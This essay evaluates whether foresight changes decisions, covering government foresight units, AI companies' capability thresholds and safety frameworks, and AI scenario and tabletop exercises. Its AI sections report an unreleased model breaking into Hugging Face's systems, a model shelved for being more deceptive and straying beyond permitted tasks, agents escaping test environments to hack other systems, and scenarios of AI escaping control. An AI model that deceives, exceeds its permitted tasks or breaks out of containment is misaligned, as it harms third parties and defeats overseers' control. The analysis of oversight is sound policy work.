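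Continuity therefore probably explains much of why Singapore's system has lasted, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two of the American units survived 11 changes of party between them. Both closures in 2025 happened under the same administration, which was cutting many other agencies, so its views may explain them better than a change of party does. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which dates from 1993, has outlasted many coalitions, so one-party rule may help a foresight body survive but isn't necessary.

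### What closing a unit reveals

A foresight unit's closure is evidence about whether powerful people wanted its work, which sometimes reflects how useful the work was. For example, if members of Congress didn't defend OTA because its studies arrived after they had voted, then OTA was failing to influence decisions, however good the studies were.

Closing a unit because its conclusions are unwelcome is different, because someone has at least read its work, as happened with the draft of *Global Trends*. Many foresight reports go unread. Part of a unit's job is to challenge the government's assumptions, and doing that well will sometimes annoy the people who pay for it. Dishonest or careless work will annoy them too, so we can't tell from the closure alone whether the unit did its job well.

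A foresight office's survival is equally weak evidence that it improves preparedness. One that costs $20 million a year can last for decades in the Pentagon because closing it would save so little of the defence budget. Staff who want it to continue also have a reason to remember its successes.

Customers' behaviour after a foresight unit closes is more informative. The Pentagon restored some of its long-range analysis within seven months, and Congress gradually rebuilt part of OTA's work inside GAO. Both seem to have wanted some of the lost work back. But customers may want reports for prestige, or to support decisions they have already made.

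Before closing a foresight unit, a government could check whether the unit's work had changed any decisions. It could take the last 20 reports and ask each official who received them for a dated document showing a plan or budget that changed as a result. Auditors with security clearance could do this even for the Office of Net Assessment. If they found three important changes, the office might seem well worth the $20 million. Finding none would give the government a better reason for closing it than any it has given.

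## Risk thresholds set in advance by AI companies

A government foresight unit can warn about a technology but can't make anyone act on the warning. Some AI companies have tried to solve this problem by deciding in advance how they will respond to warnings. They publish safety frameworks that define levels of AI ability, called capability thresholds, and set out what the company will do at each one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, laws in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on these frameworks.

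The hypothetical pump maker could set a similar threshold for its foundry. Its directors might resolve in January to drop the foundry and move £2 million to the solar design if solar panels fall below a certain price. They would have imagined a harm, chosen a sign of it, asked someone to check for that sign and agreed on a response before the choice became painful. But they could change the resolution in June, as the price approached the threshold. AI companies have the same freedom because they write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed one.

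### Claude Opus 4 and the bioweapons threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

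In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it planned to have ready for such a model (Anthropic, 2026). They included limits on who could use it, AI filters called classifiers that check requests and answers, and fast repairs when someone found a way round the filters. That month, Anthropic also began requiring itself to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold, rather than waiting for a fixed test to show that the model was dangerous.

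When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold requiring them. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), said it had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month, it could not have released a model that needed these safeguards without putting them in place.

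This is unusually good evidence that foresight changed a decision, because dated documents show the anticipated harm, the trigger, the planned response and the action in that order. They don't show what Anthropic would have done without a policy, and it might have added filters anyway to avoid the scandal of a customer making a weapon with its model. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached a similar biology threshold, but it also had a framework, so its actions don't show what a company without one would do. The threshold changed how Anthropic protected the model, but not whether it released it.

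A late revision weakens the case a little. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing its models. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, when no release was imminent.

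Anthropic's safeguards also had a large gap. The company disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in contractors' conversations with its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, because the company knows who they are, but a safeguard agreed in advance protects people only when it is switched on. Anthropic's current policy requires it to report such lapses, which may be why this one became public.

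### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that accelerates AI research. If progress became fast enough, all the other dangers in the policy could arrive before anyone was ready for them. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

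That second route has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Second, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. Third, the trend must look likely to speed up further if it continues.

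Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and use AI to check the logs for threats from employees and AI systems. It also plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically, search better for weaknesses in its filters, and publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but these measures do not include a pause. The policy recommends further measures for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot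 commit to following" these recommendations on its own.

The definition has changed repeatedly, according to Anthropic's own records.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits this into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the whole policy, two weeks after saying that the lower level was becoming hard to rule out |
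| April 2026 | It specifies that "doubling" means AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases where AI contributes a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing |

Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and most of these changes make it clearer. But when a company redefines a threshold it is approaching, outsiders will suspect that it did so to avoid crossing it.

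### How Anthropic met the threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

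Acting on expectations is sensible in principle. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is already over. The pump maker would likewise learn too late if it waited for its own sales to fall. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

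Little seems to have followed at first. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page, and he reports no pause, delay or new safeguard. Anthropic had already begun part of the planned response, launching the security projects by April. The policy was partly responsible for that early start, which also meant that the November decision changed less than it might have.

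The policy's wording may limit the effect further. Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that it concludes is over the threshold. Read literally, that duty may not apply if Anthropic has met the threshold only because it expects to cross it, and every model in the report is still below it. Its promises to delay development also cover models that it "will imminently develop", though only in some circumstances.

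### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been examining the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

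METR also checked Anthropic's public report from August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

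METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late. Anthropic had also narrowed the threshold's definition only a week before 15 July. Nothing shows that it did so to avoid crossing the threshold, but the timing makes its judgement harder to trust.

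With a plausible range as wide as METR's, the data cannot show whether the true figure was slightly above or below the threshold of 2, even though the estimate was 1.97. The decision therefore depends on what the company does when in doubt. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had treated doubt as a reason to act. In August 2026, faced with the same kind of doubt, it published the more reassuring interpretation.

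This was METR's second complaint of the year. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because they relied on a staff survey with a small sample. Anthropic gave its critics far more information than it had to, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic replied that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

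METR published its review on 5 November and Anthropic changed its position five days later, so outside review may have prompted the decision. It can't have been the only cause, because Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies also risk lawsuits if they mislead investors, so Anthropic's lawyers may have influenced the wording of the warning as much as its safety staff did.

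### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model has Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even while developing it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs.

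On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response 11 days later. For two weeks OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of its other work with Astra.

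A threshold written 16 months earlier had therefore contributed to OpenAI's costly decision to slow down. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its research and a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

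Some of the measures are easier to attribute to the 7 August determination. OpenAI says it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it had made that determination, and applied its strictest security to Astra for the same reason. The break-in alone would probably not have led to rules specific to Astra. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly $20 of computing to monitor every $100 of computing.

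OpenAI had agreed on a trigger in advance but had not finished preparing its response. It was still moving work to more secure systems after Astra had triggered the requirement, and it defined many of its new security requirements in the weeks after the break-in. It also conceded that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training that used tools. Anthropic, by contrast, had published its plans for stronger safeguards seven months before it needed them.

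OpenAI also concluded that the framework was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting it. The framework mainly covered what a finished model might help people do, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during model testing. With better foresight, OpenAI might have found that gap before the break-in.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

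A month later OpenAI made an even clearer change of plan when it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report of 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

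OpenAI appears to have applied an ordinary pre-release standard rather than a capability threshold, because the reported problem was how the model behaved, not what it could do. Similarly, if the pump maker cancelled a new pump because it leaked in its final tests, its scenario team would not deserve the credit. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a release for safety, but it is weak evidence that thresholds set in advance influence decisions.

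The cyber threshold may still have influenced the decision indirectly. In August, as part of its response to Astra and the break-in, OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test that was stricter because of that change, the threshold played some part in the decision. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the standard, its adoption date and the model's results. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

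### Looser promises and clauses about rivals

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans it expected to carry out whatever its rivals did, and recommendations it would follow only if others did too. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

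Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Deciding in advance is valuable because it binds a company when keeping its promise becomes difficult, and Anthropic dropped this promise before that could happen. The revision could still be called good foresight, since it dealt with a dilemma before it became urgent.

The policy still requires a delay in some circumstances, which depend on other companies.

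| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the AI research threshold | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Delay as needed until it at least matches their reduction of risk |
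| Competitors are close behind, and some have weak safeguards | No required delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is my reading of what the policy leaves out, and it seems the likeliest situation in a close race.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the company's October filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported a similar clause at OpenAI, which may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, which would at least make a retreat visible.

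Other revisions were smaller. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. In 2025 OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuasion from its framework and said it would address that risk through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. A forum critique from the same period, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the High threshold for cyberattacks is vague and requires automation, although AI might help human attackers enormously before it could replace them.

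Some changes made the policies stricter. Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research, and since April 2026 the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to demand an outside review of its risk reports. Overall, the revisions have added reporting and scrutiny but weakened the promise to stop.

Some employees no longer trust the companies to act on their own warnings. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Robinson's job gives his view particular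 weight. But satisfied staff rarely say so publicly, and neither account identifies a threshold that a company ignored.

### Choosing a trigger that rivals could share

If no company will stop alone, companies could agree to stop at the same point. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

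Such an agreement needs a trigger that every company can measure in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a document one word at a time and always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the right word a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2. (When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean.)

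Perplexity is quick to calculate, and using it avoids the argument over how much of a company's progress is due to AI. It may also give early warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used OpenAI's figures for a closely related measure and calculated that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing power to teach it to complete tasks. The model might become much better at breaking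 into computers while its perplexity stayed the same.

The pump maker would also have to choose between an early sign and one closer to the harm. The price of solar panels is easy to look up and moves early, but panels could become cheap without farmers buying solar pumps. Falling diesel sales would be much closer to the harm, but by then the foundry might be finished. Perplexity, like the panel price, is an early but indirect sign. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to the danger, but even researchers with access to the company's private data were unsure whether the company had crossed it by July. Tests of particular abilities, such as making weapons or attacking computers, are closer still, though each covers only one danger.

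Perplexity would therefore work better as a trigger for further testing than as the limit itself. Once a model passed an agreed level, outside evaluators could test it for specific dangers before its developer went further. The companies would need another trigger for models that improve mainly through reinforcement learning, perhaps the total computing power used to train them.

A shared limit could also restore part of Anthropic's promise to delay, since the company's policy requires it to match competitors that can make a strong case for safety. To apply that rule, Anthropic needs to know how well its competitors have contained their models' risks, which perplexity can't show because it measures only a model's ability.

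## Government scenario exercises on AI

Britain and Canada have published scenarios about advanced AI, and senior officials in several countries have rehearsed AI crises in tabletop exercises. Unlike the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, these exercises commit nobody to a response, so their value depends on what officials do afterwards. The organisers have described their methods well, but there is much less evidence of what the exercises changed.

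### Britain's five futures for 2030

In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science needed evidence on AI quickly, because the government was hosting an international summit on AI safety that November. The office did the research between April and September with more than 50 experts, whom it thanked for their help, "often with unreasonable deadlines". It had consulted over 70 by the time it finished the scenarios.

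The scenarios, which became the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), combine five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gives 32 possible combinations. The team cut these to 13 by removing those that made no sense, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In "AI Disappoints", progress slows and investors look elsewhere. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may have become so capable that nobody can test it for every use.

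The team left out anything the British government might do so that departments could test their own policies against each future. This makes sense for a testing tool, but it leaves departments to work out for themselves what difference a minister's decision would make. The report also recommends action in three "low regret" areas, namely reducing bias, improving AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. These are so broad that almost any later AI policy would fit one of them.

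The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

### What British departments did with them

The scenarios can't have prompted the original funding for the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose creation is the most obvious decision to credit to them. The government launched the institute at the summit, but in April 2023, the month the research began, it had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. The scenarios may have helped officials decide what the institute should study.

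In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the scenarios with a new set. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the old ones as "used widely across government" and in regular demand. It describes how departments used them but doesn't mention any budget, law or plan that changed. It includes one detailed example, from the health department, of how to apply the framework.

The health department chose three of the five new scenarios and extended them further into the future. All three featured highly capable AI, which the department took as given because it saw the main question as how the health system would use and govern it. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about the risks and opportunities in each scenario.

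That assumption is reasonable after three years of rapid progress, but it meant leaving out "Open Frontier", in which AI progress slows and attackers using freely available models generally outpace defenders. Anyone responsible for hospital computers would want to test their plans against that scenario. The example explains how the department tested its strategies, but it also leaves out the most important information, namely which strategies failed and what the department changed. The department may have made changes without publishing them.

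The new set has an advantage over many earlier British projects because some of the people who control budgets helped to write the scenarios. Thirteen departments and other government bodies, including the Treasury, joined the workshops.

### Canada's insights and comics

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, began its work on AI with a literature review and conversations with officials and AI experts. Its *Foresight on AI* (2025) presents ten insights, including that AI assistants could undermine the advertising that pays for free websites and that AI could give criminals abilities that only states used to have. The centre offers no "specific policy guidance" and warns that the content may not represent the government's views.

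A year later, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) added four scenarios, illustrated with comics and invented documents. In a letter dated 2035, an insurer refunds a customer $8,634.74 because its faulty AI overcharged him using data about his body, travel and friendships. In a mock news post, a bad software update shuts down more than a million robots.

The details help busy readers picture an unfamiliar future, but the scenarios are weak as a set because all four could come true at once. People use AI almost everywhere in each one, and the scenarios differ mainly in whether they focus on privacy, relationships, unreliable systems or work. An official couldn't use them to check whether a plan would survive a slowdown in AI progress or a system that resisted human control, both of which the British scenarios include.

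A committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants in Canadian departments, helped to guide the project, but no Canadian budget, law or contingency plan appears to cite either report. Canada had already launched its AI safety institute in November 2024, three months before the first report came out. Some discussion of the reports has followed, such as Amell's commentary in *AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Open Scholarship*, but this shows only that they received attention.

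Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, also co-hosted a workshop in 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe it in *AI National Security Scenarios*. A workshop co-hosted by that office is more likely to influence decisions than a public report, but no decision is known to have followed from this one.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND, the American research institute, has run the largest known series of AI exercises, which it calls "Day After AGI" exercises. RAND's researchers mostly define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Each exercise presents a security or economic crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

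Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions in one year, which used nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a robot insurgency scenario, with players acting as the president's most senior security advisers. Another *Infinite Potential* paper (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials.

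Repeating the exercise is a strength, because a recommendation from a single run may come from one forceful participant. If most of ten groups recommend the same thing, the recommendation more likely reflects the problem itself, although it could also reflect how RAND wrote the scenario.

RAND's European branch ran a similar exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the first round, the government could put pressure on the developer. It lost that leverage in the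 second, when a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download.

Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. Afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance for declaring an AI incident a national crisis, reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure was, and their own experts to test AI models.

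The exercise's call for independent testing is weaker evidence than its call for thresholds, because one of the organisers, the AI Security Institute, tests AI models, and the scenario gave players a developer whose claims they couldn't check. The case for thresholds is stronger because the lack of them slowed the players down during the exercise.

None of the three governments is known to have adopted such a threshold. RAND published the findings only in July 2026, so it is early to judge. If they followed the timetable Hallett recommended after Covid-19, each government would publish an action plan by the end of 2026.

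No government has a similar duty to respond to the American series. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre starts its own projects and funds them from gifts and RAND's income. It is therefore free to choose awkward subjects, but the officials who attend don't have to report to anyone on what they learned. Counts of sessions and player hours show how much attention the exercises received but don't measure their effects.

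### *AI 2027* and its most famous reader

Probably the most widely discussed AI scenario came from outside government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human experts by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, American leaders slow down enough to keep control, and in the other they race China and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

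In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Few foresight teams reach such a powerful reader. Two months later, the White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

The scenario may not have influenced the plan at all. Vance could also have accepted its forecast and concluded that America needed to win, which is nearly the opposite of its warning. To find out, we would need drafts or minutes showing what officials proposed before and after reading it. No American budget, order or contingency plan is known to cite the scenario.

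*AI 2027* may have influenced other scenarios. Both it and Britain's "Take-Off" scenario describe AI that speeds up its own development, a race between the United States and China, and a leaked memo suggesting that a system is escaping control. But the British report does not list *AI 2027* as a source, and these ideas were common among AI researchers before either was published.

The freight experiments found that a single detailed story can also pull readers' judgement towards it. This is a particular risk when the story's authors change their minds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, but they call the difference "of limited operational consequence". That seems wrong for a ministry, which could pass a law and staff an agency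 in three years.

### Why decision-makers underuse forecasts

Sarma and colleagues' review, published through RAND in April 2026, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. AI models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it. The researchers did not search the literature systematically, so the review is a better guide to the arguments than to the overall balance of evidence.

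One explanation for why decision-makers underuse forecasts is that a forecast seldom shows what difference a decision would make. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that an AI-enabled attack will shut down hospital computers next year. A health minister deciding whether to spend £50 million on backup systems also needs to know the chance of a shutdown with those systems in place. If they would cut it to 5 per cent, the money may be well spent, but if they would cut it only to 19 per cent, the minister should probably spend the money on something else.

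Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend combining scenarios with forecasts of what would happen under different government actions. They also recommend that senior officials direct this work, because agencies rarely combine the two methods on their own.

The review describes a dispute over how much to prepare. Supporters of early preparation argue that being caught out by AGI would be far worse than building testing laboratories too soon, especially since the laboratories would be useful anyway. Critics reply that excessive caution does real harm that is hard to see, such as creating rules that only large companies can afford to follow or discouraging research that nobody then attempts. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that would be worthwhile whichever side is right, such as hiring technical experts. This avoids much of the dispute, but a government still has to decide how many experts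 to hire.

Their most practical advice is to set explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. When a trigger is met, officials would review any plan that assumes slower progress.

The same review warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic policy change. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires officials to meet and reconsider but leaves the decision to them. Such a weak trigger is easier to agree on, but officials could comply with it by holding a meeting that changes nothing.

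The examples also show that good triggers are hard to choose. The British report cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI, dated 10 April 2026, that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. A government that adopted the first trigger that month might have found that it had already been met. The second trigger would be as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

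National AI strategies could, in principle, connect foresight to action better than separate reports do. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) maps how these strategies link their goals, foresight methods and policy tools. It finds that the more coherent strategies tied economic goals closely to innovation funding, while ethical goals often lacked matching regulation. This fits the wider pattern of funding new products more readily than limits on them.

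The study has serious limits. It is a preprint, and it gives its sample size as "15-20" strategies, even though an exact count was possible. It also assessed whether the documents were coherent, not whether governments carried them out, so a country could score well with a strategy that nobody funded.

### What moved governments in 2026

Governments made large decisions on AI in 2026, and it is possible to check whether foresight work informed them. In June a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing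 in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The order resembles a recommendation the RAND review made two months earlier, that the government assess models before companies deploy them. But the idea predates the review, as the US government had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

The export-control action looks even less like the result of an exercise. It targeted two models, relied on powers designed for exports and lasted 19 days. A government that had rehearsed the problem would more likely have had a procedure ready. This is an inference from the timing and the powers used, and secrecy limits how far anyone can check it. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details, so an internal exercise may have played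 some part.

The European Union, by contrast, followed a timetable set in its AI Act of 2024 rather than reacting to events in 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

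Events shaped what the EU's AI Act covers. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's success from late 2022 made the issue urgent. No scenario exercise is known to have been decisive. Still, legal authority is part of preparedness, and the EU had it in place when AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

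That authority may not cover how companies test their models. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test them, but some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). OpenAI's framework had a similar weakness. A tabletop exercise in 2023 about a model that escaped during testing could have exposed the problem while lawmakers were still writing the act.

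### When the exercise is slower than the technology

The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete in about 50% of attempts. This length grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months.

Suppose a ministry starts a year-long exercise when AI can do one-hour tasks. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every three months, AI could do 16-hour tasks by the time the ministry finished. If the ministry then took 15 months to publish, as Britain did with its first scenarios, AI could by then do tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The trend may not continue, and AI has improved especially fast at software. But a much slower trend would still make many of the exercise's technical assumptions obsolete.

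Canada's first report is a small example of the problem. In February 2025, Policy Horizons Canada still described GPT-4 Turbo as the most powerful general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had released it in November 2023 and had already replaced it. The RAND team had similar trouble even though AI wrote its drafts. During the last weeks of drafting, four companies released major new models within 25 days.

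Forecasts can become outdated just as quickly. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had put it at 2060. A ministry that based a plan on the 2060 date would have lost more than a decade of expected preparation time in a year.

Some parts of a scenario exercise go out of date faster than others. When the British team revised its scenarios, it kept nearly all of the original uncertainties and made the effect on jobs a separate one, but it rewrote all the evidence and every scenario. It also described what AI might do by 2030 instead of tracking individual models. A team could therefore keep the same uncertainties for several years and update the evidence every few months, which would be much faster than starting again. Short exercises like RAND's two-hour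 ones are also easier to update, but they leave little time to work out who would pay for a response.

Scenario exercises that take a long time to run are still useful for decisions that governments make slowly. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to pass the laws and build the programmes that would support large numbers of displaced workers. A ministry can start that work without knowing which AI model will be best in a few months. An official who must decide within days whether to restrict a newly released model needs current test results and the legal power to act on them.

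## Conditions under which foresight changed decisions

Test results and legal powers are of little use unless somebody has the job of acting on them. The table compares 14 of the cases so far, which differ in whether anyone had that job and in many other ways. Its last column uses the five steps of noticing, interpreting, deciding, committing resources and benefiting. The entries rely on public records, so a "no" may only mean that an organisation kept a plan or a check private.

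| Case | Who asked for the work | Decision it served | Who could act | Response agreed beforehand | Follow-up checked | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's scenarios, 1971–73 | Its planning department | How many refineries and tankers to build | Managers across the company | No | Informally, by the planners | Deciding, until the embargo |
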